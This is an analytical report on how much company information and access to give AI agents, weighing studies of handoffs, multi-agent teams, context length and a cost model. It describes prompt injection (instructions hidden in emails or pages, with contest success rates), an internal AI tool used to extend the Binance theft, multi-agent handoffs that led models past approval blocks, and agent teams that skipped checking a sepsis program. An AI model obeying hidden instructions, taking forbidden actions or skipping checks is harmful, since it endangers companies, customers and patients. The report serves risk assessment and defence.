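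Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 of its users. Those with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of their work that AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said that it lacked the judgement, awareness of context and situational reasoning their work required. This is some evidence that workers notice and care when AI lacks context. But the question was about what AI could *never* do, so these respondents presumably don't think that connecting it to their email would solve the problem.

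### Agents that companies have put into use

The most useful study of what agents are allowed to do at work is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in full or pilot use. Many of the agents were used in finance, technology or corporate services.

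Most of these agents had little autonomy. Of 60 systems, 68% took about ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent worked within a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside an isolated copy of the system with rigorous automatic checks.

One of the 20 cases is an agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't decide to do something else. Other teams let their agents read live systems but not change them, or let them write code that went into use only after passing tests.

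Many of these narrowly defined agents still used private information. Among about 29 systems, 90% took in data from databases and 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data. With so few systems, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 83%, even if the sample had been random. It still suggests that access to company data is not a good test of whether a system is context-rich. The insurance agent needs a patient's medical records, but it uses them as inputs to one defined task, so it is a scoped tool even though it handles very sensitive material.

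The teams also said in the interviews that reliability was their main difficulty, and that they deliberately gave up some capability to keep the agents under control. They found errors hard to catch because few jobs outside programming come with quick automatic tests. If an AI agent handling insurance makes a mistake, nobody might notice until an insurer refuses to pay. The teams that picked the most powerful models described the running costs as negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time they saved, so they didn't choose short, structured workflows to save money. That is a further reason to doubt that business customers carefully ration the context they send.

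Pan and colleagues' sample isn't representative. They found many of their respondents through events and professional networks connected with Berkeley, and some companies refused to take part. The interviewees were also using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are well behind what companies can buy now. The study is good evidence that customers have paid for narrow agents and found them useful, but weaker evidence about what they would choose today.

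Small businesses seem to be more cautious still. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos. Of the small-business workers who used AI, 6% said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement, while 64% mainly used it for personal tasks such as drafting and summarising. Nearly half of workers cited privacy or security as a barrier to using AI.

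*State of AI* (2026) analyzes logs from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, while the average response grew from about 150 to 400. Nearly all the growth in prompts came from programming, where requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens. Prompts in every other category stayed fairly short. The data don't show whether customers outside software want less context or want it but can't easily supply it.

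The connector figures leave the same doubt. SaaStr, citing a December 2025 report by OpenAI, says that one in four organisations paying for ChatGPT Enterprise had not turned on its connectors to company data. SaaStr suggests that these customers are wasting the product. Some may be, but others may have security departments that forbid connectors, or may get their money's worth from pasted text. The other three-quarters turned the connectors on, but their employees may not use them much.

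OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) makes a more favourable case for context. It reports that firms in the top 10% for AI use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user each month as typical firms, and that the gap has widened alongside greater use of features that connect agents to company context and tools. This could mean that context makes AI more useful, or that enthusiastic firms use more of everything, including connectors. Some gap is guaranteed because the leading firms are defined by their heavy use, and OpenAI sells the features that connect agents to context. OpenAI also reports that customers are tired of separate AI products "that don't talk to each other", which is a complaint about handoffs, and offers this as a reason to buy its own agent platform.

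Finally, people's interruptions suggest how often an agent lacks information that its user has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 times people interrupted Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. But people interrupted only about 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience, so they interrupted for this reason in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. Claude Code asked for missing credentials or access in 12% of the cases where it stopped by itself.

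These rates understate the problem, because a user can also wait for Claude to finish and then explain what it got wrong. They also come from software work, where Claude can usually look up what it needs. Still, few other adoption figures bear directly on missing context, and a company could collect similar ones for its own agents. If people keep interrupting an agent to tell it the same kind of fact, it is probably worth giving the agent access to that information.

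The same study found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. On Anthropic's API, 73% of agents' tool calls still appeared to have a human involved in some way.

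If people are merely slow to trust agents, these limits should loosen with experience. But five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had other reasons as well. They had restricted what their agents could do, or where they could use them, because the agents had to work with older systems and follow existing security and compliance rules. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but those rules would still apply.

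## Building a broad service from narrowly scoped parts

Even if context is valuable, a company may not need to put it all in one system. It could divide its records among several narrowly scoped tools. This would also suit a company whose security rules forbid giving any one AI system access to most of its records.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues for dividing AI work among many specialized services. People value AI for services such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, Drexler wrote, and no single service needs every ability. Each can deliver a bounded result with limited time and resources. Other services match incoming tasks to a suitable provider, combine the results, and build a new provider when none fits. Drexler called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services" and argued that together the services could do whatever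 a single general AI could do.

Drexler drew on the way companies already work. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations each require a lot of specialised knowledge, little of which the others need. A chemical plant needs someone to coordinate all four, but Drexler thought the coordinator's knowledge would overlap only slightly with the specialists'. If he is right, even the coordinating part of a large AI system can be fairly narrow.

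Drexler wanted to limit the task more than the knowledge behind it. A good translation system may need knowledge of chemistry, sport and history, but its only task is to translate. He also thought it natural to give each component only the information relevant to its task, which would usually exclude information about the component's general circumstances. Critics with different designs would check each proposal. These measures would make it hard for the components to collude in deceiving people.

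Drexler's chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value" is about a single AI that keeps modifying itself and pursues open-ended goals. It doesn't deny that customers will want context-rich agents, though its title may suggest that. Drexler expected people to want agents for particular jobs and counted those agents as services. An agent that reads a company's whole message archive to prepare a launch checklist could easily be one of these services, so his argument leaves open how much company information each service should get.

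Drexler mentions the criticism that developing so many specialised systems would cost too much. That criticism matters less now that developers can build every component on one general-purpose model. But the same change weakens part of his case. In 2019 he could point out that different networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French. Developers now need another reason to divide the work, and AI critics that all run on the same model may well share its mistakes.

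He concedes that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody meant to build, and says this needs further study. For a buyer, the more immediate objection is that a single agent may do better work, because information can get lost wherever a task is divided.

### One complaint, three handoffs

Suppose a customer of the subscription company from the billing example paid $600 for a year, cancelled after six months and got $200 back. She emails the company to say that half of her payment would be $300, that a salesperson also promised to return her $80 set-up fee, and that this is her third email. The company handles complaints with four scoped tools, which read the email, check the account, decide what to do and write the reply. A manager has to approve any extra payment over $50.

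| Handoff | Passes on | Leaves out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading to checking | Customer number; "refund too low"; $300 expected | The salesperson's promise; the two earlier emails | Only the customer, since no later tool sees her email |
| Checking to deciding | Dates and payments; "no special terms" | The fact that the tool searched only the billing records | The sales team, if anyone asks |
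| Deciding to replying | "Pay $100 more; manager to confirm" | The rule against promising money before a manager approves | The finance department, after the reply has gone out |

The customer gets a polite email that promises $100 without approval and doesn't address the set-up fee. Each tool did its job fairly well, but none could compare the reply with the original complaint. The company could fix the first handoff by attaching the customer's email to the case for every tool to read, which requires far less access than opening its message archive to them all.

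### What handoffs lose, and what long contexts lose

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a handoff similar to the third one on six model configurations. A reviewer model read the full record and correctly identified something that blocked the next action, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and a model in a separate call chose an action without seeing the full record. When the handoff stated the block directly, the last model never took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the problem for somebody else to resolve, the block was no longer treated as binding in 76.7% of cases, and the last model took the forbidden action in 60.8%. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality.

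These rates don't measure how often ordinary systems fail, because the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the block, and the last model was instructed to proceed if the only obstacle was a caveat.

Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added four facts: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. So the last model needed a few more lines of text rather than access to everything the reviewer had read. A component can apparently obey an approval rule without knowing who gives the approval. When that fact was left out, the model still recognised the block in 92.2% of runs (compared with 99.2%) and took no forbidden actions.

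A better form won't help if the first component doesn't identify a fact as important, as with the salesperson's promise. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a handoff loss for all six models tested, which came from two providers.

A single agent loses information too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the software around an agent shortens a tool's output to fit a size limit before the model reads it, which can permanently remove evidence. The agent may also use the remaining information less reliably as its context grows.

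*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this second problem against the loss at handoffs. In its illustrative example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, while an agent that keeps everything it has read fails on about 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff to a fresh agent adds roughly a 2% chance of failure.

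The job succeeds only if every step does, so Anchan and Sen add up the logarithms of the steps' success rates. With their figures, handing over to a fresh agent after every transaction, instead of using a single agent throughout, changes this sum by (L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215) on a ledger of L transactions. The change is negative from L = 2 to L = 21 and positive after that, so a single agent is the better choice for short ledgers and a chain of fresh agents for long ones.

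They also measured both kinds of loss for a real model on a ledger task, and used the measurements to predict that agents handling five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The divided system did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they didn't try shorter ledgers, so the predicted crossover is untested. A ledger is also probably easier to divide than a complaint.

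Some theorists have proved that a single decision-maker can't do worse than a team with the same information. According to Anchan and Sen, the proofs assume that the decision-maker uses a long context as effectively as a short one. Experimental results have been mixed. Anchan and Sen report that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that extra agents helped with some kinds of task but cut performance by up to 70% on sequential planning.

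### Copying the organisation chart

In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Canhui Liu (2026) compared seven ways of arranging the agents by running the same 8,000 simulated office tasks through each. The tasks varied in seven respects, such as how easily they divide, how much their parts depend on one another and how easily someone can check the result.

Three of these arrangements copy human organisations: a pipeline in which each agent passes work to the next, a manager that divides the work and combines the results, and a committee that debates. In a fourth, agents coordinate through a shared record of the task and its evidence. An adaptive system changes its arrangement to suit the task. Liu's efficiency score multiplies quality by the chance of success and divides the result by a measure of cost that includes passing context and checking it.

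| Arrangement | Simulated success | Simulated efficiency | Quality, commercial models | Efficiency, commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 39% | 12.8 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Pipeline | 34% | 8.5 | 89.0 | 39.9 |
| Manager | 28% | 4.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Committee | 15% | 0.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Market with contracts | 46% | 12.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Shared record | 59% | 20.4 | 94.1 | 45.1 |
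| Adaptive | 64% | 24.2 | 92.6 | 53.6 |

In the simulation, all three human-style arrangements did worse than a single agent, and the shared record did much better. Liu attributes the poor results to managers losing information each time they summarize and to committees of similar agents mostly repeating the same errors. But no AI model performed these 8,000 tasks. The results follow from assumptions Liu built in, such as that passing context costs more when the parts of a task depend on one another, and don't show how real agents behave.

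The last two columns come from real models working on software repair, long documents, legal review and research summaries, with only 12 runs per arrangement. The shared record beat the single agent by two points on quality, but the single agent was by far the most efficient. The pipeline failed two of its 12 runs. In another eight runs per arrangement with weaker open models, the pipeline scored highest on quality at 76.2, followed by the shared record at 72.5 and the single agent at 68.6. Most of the evidence for shared records over pipelines therefore comes from the simulation.

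### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can also have access to everything they need and fail to look at it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both requirements was impossible with this data. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders that ran on the same model. All nine shared one workspace, so any coder could have run the assembled program.

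With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Treating fewer patients also saves money, so the teams had settled on a trade-off, not simply written bad code. The same model usually avoided that trade-off when it worked alone.

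To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to attempt a fix if they did. Across the five models, single agents led teams by an average of 24 points, and adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that responsibility had become diffuse, with each coder keeping to its own module and none taking charge of the whole program.

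That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them, so the adjustment can't prove that they caused the gap. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of a 12-point gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant. Mythos Preview also had the smallest gap on this task, so a team's performance on one task doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

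Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the models. In the most effective remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both changes caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than an ordinary team. Appointing a safety lead alone added 26 points, and the specification alone added 15.

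The coders in this experiment were narrow because of their assignments, not their permissions. If the manager had given each one access only to its own module, none could have noticed the missed patients. The remedy gave one component a view of the whole system.

That view doesn't have to be very wide. The complaint service could add a fifth tool that reads the customer's email, the draft reply and the approval rule, and can stop the reply from being sent. It would catch the unapproved $100 and the missing answer about the set-up fee, though it couldn't confirm the salesperson's promise without access to the sales records.

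### One agent for everyone, or one each

A company can also divide AI work by user, so that each employee or customer has a separate agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator that served everybody. In tests of up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, the separate agents produced worse results for the group in every setting.

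In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. Many agents never did anything, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the share that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of 16.

Missing information explains only part of this. In a simulated clinic, facts about an urgent patient sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to get such a patient a timely appointment, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. In a setting where personal assistants placed group orders, one user's special request nearly always went to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in its context before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending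 on the model.

Fairly simple changes made teams of separate agents much more successful. When a software check made agents read their messages before ordering, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without it. In the clinic, extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that much of the separate agents' disadvantage was avoidable, but not that they are the better design, because better instructions might have helped the coordinator too.

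These results are stronger evidence for a shared agent than for a context-rich one. The clinic's coordinator handles every caller's request, but it doesn't need information from the clinic's accounts or staff messages. A company could offer it as a scoped tool for booking appointments.

### Narrow components and narrow systems

The clinic also provides some evidence for shared records. All its agents could read the same patient notes and calendar. Opus 5 teams that relied on these alone succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could also send messages. With most of the other models, teams without messaging did about as well as teams with it, or better.

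But a shared record doesn't coordinate agents by itself. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had the same record and eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol averaged 6.00 completed jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Identical agents with the same information presumably tend to make the same choice at the same time.

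A shared record can bring back the breadth that the division was meant to avoid, depending on what it contains and which tools can read it. A file on one complaint might hold the email, the relevant contract terms, the decision and the approval status. Every tool could read the whole file and still have information about only one customer. If the company instead puts every file in one archive and lets every tool search it, each tool becomes a context-rich component, however narrow its assigned task. The company can prevent this by giving tools access to one file at a time and hiding the fields that each tool doesn't need.

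A component is narrow if it receives only the information and permissions its task requires, and a system is narrow only if this is also true of all its components taken together. The four complaint tools are narrow components, but the service they form can read customers' emails, interpret contracts and pay out money. If the company connects it to similar services for pricing, sales and hiring, the result could be very broad even though no component has changed. Carlsmith's automated chief executive also consists of limited parts. Drexler was particularly concerned about systems people might build to maximize money.

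Someone who buys a service that resolves complaints from start to finish may not notice whether it runs on one context-rich agent or five narrowly scoped tools, so demand for broad services is weak evidence of demand for broad components. Narrow components may be enough to keep each model from learning about its overseers, but they don't limit what the whole service does. A company that wants a limited service also has to set limits on the whole, such as a cap on the total it can refund in a day.

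## Deciding how much context to grant

Whether a company uses one agent or five scoped tools, it must decide what each of them may read. A sensible procedure is to start with the least information the task needs and measure the results, then add one layer of information at a time, measuring again after each, and stop when the next layer would lose money.

To compare layers, it needs one figure for each:

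net value per task = success rate × value of a success − running cost − expected loss

The value of a success is what the company gains when the AI gets a task right. Running cost includes token charges and the time people spend checking the work. Expected loss is the average cost of errors and exposed information, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $5,000 counts as 50 cents. If a colleague notices a failed attempt and redoes the work, the attempt earns nothing, but if a customer receives a letter with the wrong price and the company has to honour that price, the difference from the correct price counts as expected loss. The cost of a leak also counts, even when the task succeeded.

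### An invented example

Suppose the subscription company from the billing example uses an agent to handle 100,000 contract renewals a year. The company could give the agent only the contract, or add the customer's records, then staff email, then all its other files. All the figures here are invented.

| Access | Success rate | Running cost | Expected loss | Net value at $40 per success | Net value at $400 per success |
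|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | 70% | $0.50 | $0.10 | $27.40 | $279.40 |
| Plus customer records | 82% | $0.90 | $0.50 | $31.40 | $326.60 |
| Plus email | 85% | $1.60 | $1.50 | $30.90 | $336.90 |
| Plus all company files | 86% | $3.00 | $4.00 | $27.40 | $337.00 |

If a successful renewal is worth $40, the company should not extend the agent's access beyond customer records. Access to email would raise the success rate by three percentage points, which is worth $1.20 per renewal, but it would add $1.70 in running costs and expected losses. If a success is worth $400, those three points are worth $12, and the widest access is the best option by 10 cents.

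A layer of context breaks even when the value of a success equals the layer's extra cost divided by the extra success it brings. That value is about $7 for customer records, about $57 for email, and $390 for all company files.

A small improvement can justify a lot of extra context when the work is valuable. This is a reason to expect stronger demand for context-rich agents in expensive work than in cheap, routine work.

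But the example keeps expected losses the same while the value of a success rises tenfold, and a mistake on a large contract probably costs more than one on a small contract. If expected losses also rose tenfold, the four net values at $400 would be $278.50, $322.10, $323.40 and $301. Email would then be slightly better than customer records alone, and opening all the files would be clearly worse than either. A company should therefore check how much more an error in its most valuable work would cost before it widens access for that work.

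The company also couldn't easily confirm a 10-cent advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 85% and 86% success, it would need to test about 19,500 renewals at each level of access. About 195 at each level would be enough to detect the jump from 70% to 82%. Testing the same renewals at both levels would reduce these numbers, but such a small difference is hardly worth the effort. Since the company can't undo a leak and can open more files later, it should choose the narrower access.

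### What extra text does to performance

More text can make a model's answers worse. If the company tests its agent on realistic, cluttered files, the measured success rate already includes this effect, so the company doesn't need to subtract it again. Knowing what causes the problem still helps, because some clutter is much more harmful than the rest.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short maths, general knowledge and coding problems. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the inputs grew, even when the models could recite all the relevant facts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, could copy out 970 of 1,000 exam questions exactly when each was part of a 30,000-token input, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Even 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's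 score on school maths problems by seven points, though the model could still add up variables perfectly.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) argues that input length is mostly not what causes errors, at least when a model only has to find a fact. Liu hid a sentence giving a four-digit "secret code" among other text and asked small open models for the code. One model with 1.5 billion parameters found it at least 96% of the time among 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. When the other text was similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 tokens or more.

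Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same thing. On shorter inputs, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when the input had no such contradiction, and 25% to 52% of the time when it had at least one.

The mathematics of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input, suggests why. Each token gets a score, and the share of attention that goes to the right answer is

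e^s ÷ (e^s + the sum of e^t over all other tokens)

where s is the answer's score and t is the score of another token. As an illustration, suppose the answer scores 8 and a thousand unrelated tokens each score 0. The answer keeps about 75% of the attention. One rival that also scores 8 would reduce this to 43%, more damage than the thousand unrelated tokens did together.

Across about 126,000 trials, the attention left on the right answer explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this strong correlation doesn't prove the cause.

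Staff email is likely to contain many outdated terms that an agent could mistake for current ones. The emails about a contract, for example, may include two earlier offers and a withdrawn discount as well as the final price. Vishnyakova describes a similar mistake by Gemini 3, which ignored a file she had attached and reasoned about documents from a different prompt. Gemini's explanation was that the documents contained "similar expressions", but a model's account of its own mistakes isn't very reliable. A company that adds email to an agent's context should try to remove superseded offers, or at least label them with dates.

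The two studies also disagree about an experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model but left a gap of the same length. Performance still fell, which seemed to show that length alone does harm. When Liu repeated this with the secret codes, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. The drop may therefore come from the unusual gap rather than the length. But blank space lowered one model's score on exam questions from 59% to 36%, so length can still hurt when a model has to reason. Liu's models were tiny by current standards and those of Du and colleagues are old, so neither study provides a figure for the model a company uses now.

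Evidence from a newer model favours a larger context window. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, with a context window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though it could also keep files and notes outside the context in both setups. The test varied how much information the agent could hold in context, rather than how much company information it could search.

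Cutting an agent's context can hurt its performance. *CORVUS* (2026) describes two common methods, dropping old tool outputs and having another model summarise the agent's history. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents with an ordinary context, a compressed one and one padded with extra text. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell by about 36% with an ordinary context and by half with a compressed one. Padded agents did worse overall than those with an ordinary context, but their odds fell at about the same rate. Long chains of dependent steps seem to be hard in themselves, and compression can remove information a later step needs.

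Choosing good sources at the start is usually safer than cutting text when it gets too long. An agent with too many places to look can also waste effort. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that models on long searches gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers well before they filled their context windows, and did so more often as failed attempts accumulated. Telling them to keep searching had little effect. A renewals agent with access to every file might fail in the same way when it looks for a promise that nobody made.

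### Paying for the text and preparing it

An agent's token bill can grow much faster than the amount it reads, because the software usually resends the accumulated context to the model at every step. Suppose each of 20 steps adds 5,000 tokens. The agent gathers 100,000 tokens, but the model processes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, that costs $2.10, compared with 20 cents if the model processed each token once. With 40 steps, the bill would be $8.20, nearly four times as much for twice the reading. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the increase but doesn't eliminate it. The extra money is also wasted if the added text doesn't help, as with the machine-written context files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

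Preparing information for an agent takes much more work up front than giving it access to a shared drive. Bakal describes 87 "skills" at Yahoo, packages of company knowledge written for AI agents. Each is meant to include its purpose, the procedure, the tools to use, the rules that apply, what to do next, automatic checks on the result and descriptive data.

Yahoo's engineers reported time savings that add up to about 174 hours a week. If each skill took ten hours to write and check (an invented figure), the collection would take 870 hours to build and would break even in five weeks. If the real saving were a tenth of what the engineers reported, breaking even would take nearly a year, not counting upkeep. Bakal also cites a study of 2,303 context files, which found that developers keep revising them, much as they revise a program's settings. Only 14.5% of the files included security or governance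 rules, so a company that relies on existing files may have to add these itself.

A company can spread the cost of preparing information over all the tasks that use it, so the same layer of context can be worth paying for at a large company but not at a small one. In the renewals example, customer records add $4 of net value per $40 renewal. That comes to $400,000 a year for a company with 100,000 renewals, but only $2,000 for one with 500, which might not cover the cost of tidying up its customer database.

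### Leaks and hostile text

An agent can succeed at its task and still reveal something it shouldn't. The renewals agent might persuade a customer to sign by mentioning the discount a competitor gets. Human staff make such mistakes too, but an agent that can open everything could make them in any letter it writes. Access rules attached to an employee or a channel reduce the risk if everyone who sees the agent's answer is allowed to see the information behind it.

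Information can also leak from one component of an AI system to another and influence the second component's decisions. Vishnyakova therefore lists isolation among five tests of good context, along with relevance, sufficiency, economy and provenance. A company could look for leaks by putting invented facts in files the task doesn't need and counting how often they appear in the agent's output.

A different danger is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, document or web page, hoping that an agent will follow them. Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* describes a contest that offered $170,000 to people who could make AI agents break their rules. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. Even the best model broke its rules in 1.5% of attempts.

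Those were 2025 agents facing people who were paid to beat them, so a company shouldn't expect 1.5% of its email to take over its agent. But a determined attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance, 46 attempts would give even odds of at least one success.

The expected loss from hostile text is the chance that a task includes some, times the chance that it works, times the damage the agent could then do. Wider access tends to increase both how often an agent meets hostile text and how much damage it can do, and if both double, the expected loss quadruples. A customer can also put hostile text in a contract, but an agent that can read only that contract can leak very little.

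As an invented example, suppose one renewal in 100,000 includes a serious attack, and 1.5% of these attacks work. If a hijacked agent with access to email could do $5 million of damage, the expected loss would be 75 cents per renewal, half of the $1.50 in the table. With access to all company files, the damage might be $20 million and the expected loss $3, three-quarters of the $4 in the table.

### The Binance theft

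In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's account. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold and transfer its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues. In September, they used a fake job interview to infect another engineer's work computer.

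On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. On one of them, they found a permission to deploy software. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a program that launched the theft. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026), but North Korea denies the accusation.

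Only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to the wallets. The AI tool helped the attackers get from the computer they had infected to two that belonged to wallet engineers, so the possible loss was far larger than one infected laptop would suggest. A company estimating the possible loss from a hijacked tool therefore has to count everything an attacker could reach through it, including things unrelated to the tool's job.

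Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new part of the attack. The attackers otherwise used a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in The National's *Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack* (2026) that the hackers also used AI to analyse the company's systems faster. Both may be right, since AI can speed up an attack that would have worked without it.

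Segal's point is a good reason not to blame the whole $6.3 billion on the AI tool. The attackers might have found another way to the wallet engineers' computers, and a narrower deployment permission might have stopped them even after they reached those computers. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance didn't specify what the tool was or how the hackers used it, so it may not have been a context-rich agent. The theft shows that a company's own AI can extend an attack, but we can't tell from one case how often this will happen.

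Some precautions reduce the possible loss without taking useful information away from the agent. In ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security recommends dividing assets so that an attacker who gets into one part can't reach the rest. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system in a new environment and changed its internal AI tools and access controls. The renewals company could let its agent open only one customer's files at a time and have a person send the letters. This would greatly reduce what a hijacker could get while leaving the agent nearly all the context it needs.

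### How the calculation goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to leave out rare, large losses. In the invented example above, the renewals company faces one serious attack a year, with a 1.5% chance of success. It therefore has an 86% chance of going ten years without such a loss. If it estimated expected losses from its own records, it would probably put the loss from such attacks at zero.

That would be enough to change the decision. Without the 75 cents for hostile text, the net value of adding email at $40 per success rises from $30.90 to $31.65, just above the $31.40 for customer records (assuming the losses at narrower levels don't include such attacks). The company would widen access because nothing had gone wrong yet. It would do better to estimate losses from hostile text using other companies' incidents and attacks it stages on its own agent, and to revise the estimates as conditions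 change. Zhao, for example, expects another six to 12 months of heightened threats in his industry.

An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could close the company. The Block's *Binance*, an account favourable to the exchange, puts the theft at about 4% of Binance's total holdings. Mt. Gox, an earlier exchange, lost most of its bitcoin and shut down. The 4% figure somewhat understates the damage to Binance, because most of those holdings back customers' balances and Binance had to cover the loss with its own money. A company should first rule out any level of access that could produce a loss it wouldn't survive, then compare the net values of the remaining levels.

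Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the company. If the renewals agent exposes customers' bank details, the customers may spend weeks dealing with fraud that never appears in the company's accounts. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to grant too much access.

Tests that include only easy tasks make context look less useful than it is. Suppose 90% of renewals are routine and the agent gets 87% of them right, with or without email. The other 10% involve a special promise, and email raises success on these from 37% to 67%. Overall success then rises from 82% to 85%, as in the table. A test on routine renewals alone would show no benefit from email, while a sales demonstration built around special promises would show a gain of 30 points.

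Both results would be accurate for the cases tested but would lead to a poor decision about the whole business. If each success is worth $40, email access loses $1.70 on each routine renewal and gains $10.30 on each special one. If the customer records show which renewals are special, the company can give the agent access to email for those alone. That would raise the average net value to $32.43, which is higher than for any single level of access in the table.

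The company can also divide the layers more finely, because a layer that loses money may just be too big. Suppose it gives the agent only the past year's messages with the customer concerned, instead of all staff email. If this raised success to 84.5%, with a running cost of $1.30 and an expected loss of $0.80, the net value at $40 would be $31.70. That is better than customer records alone, even though opening all the email was worse.

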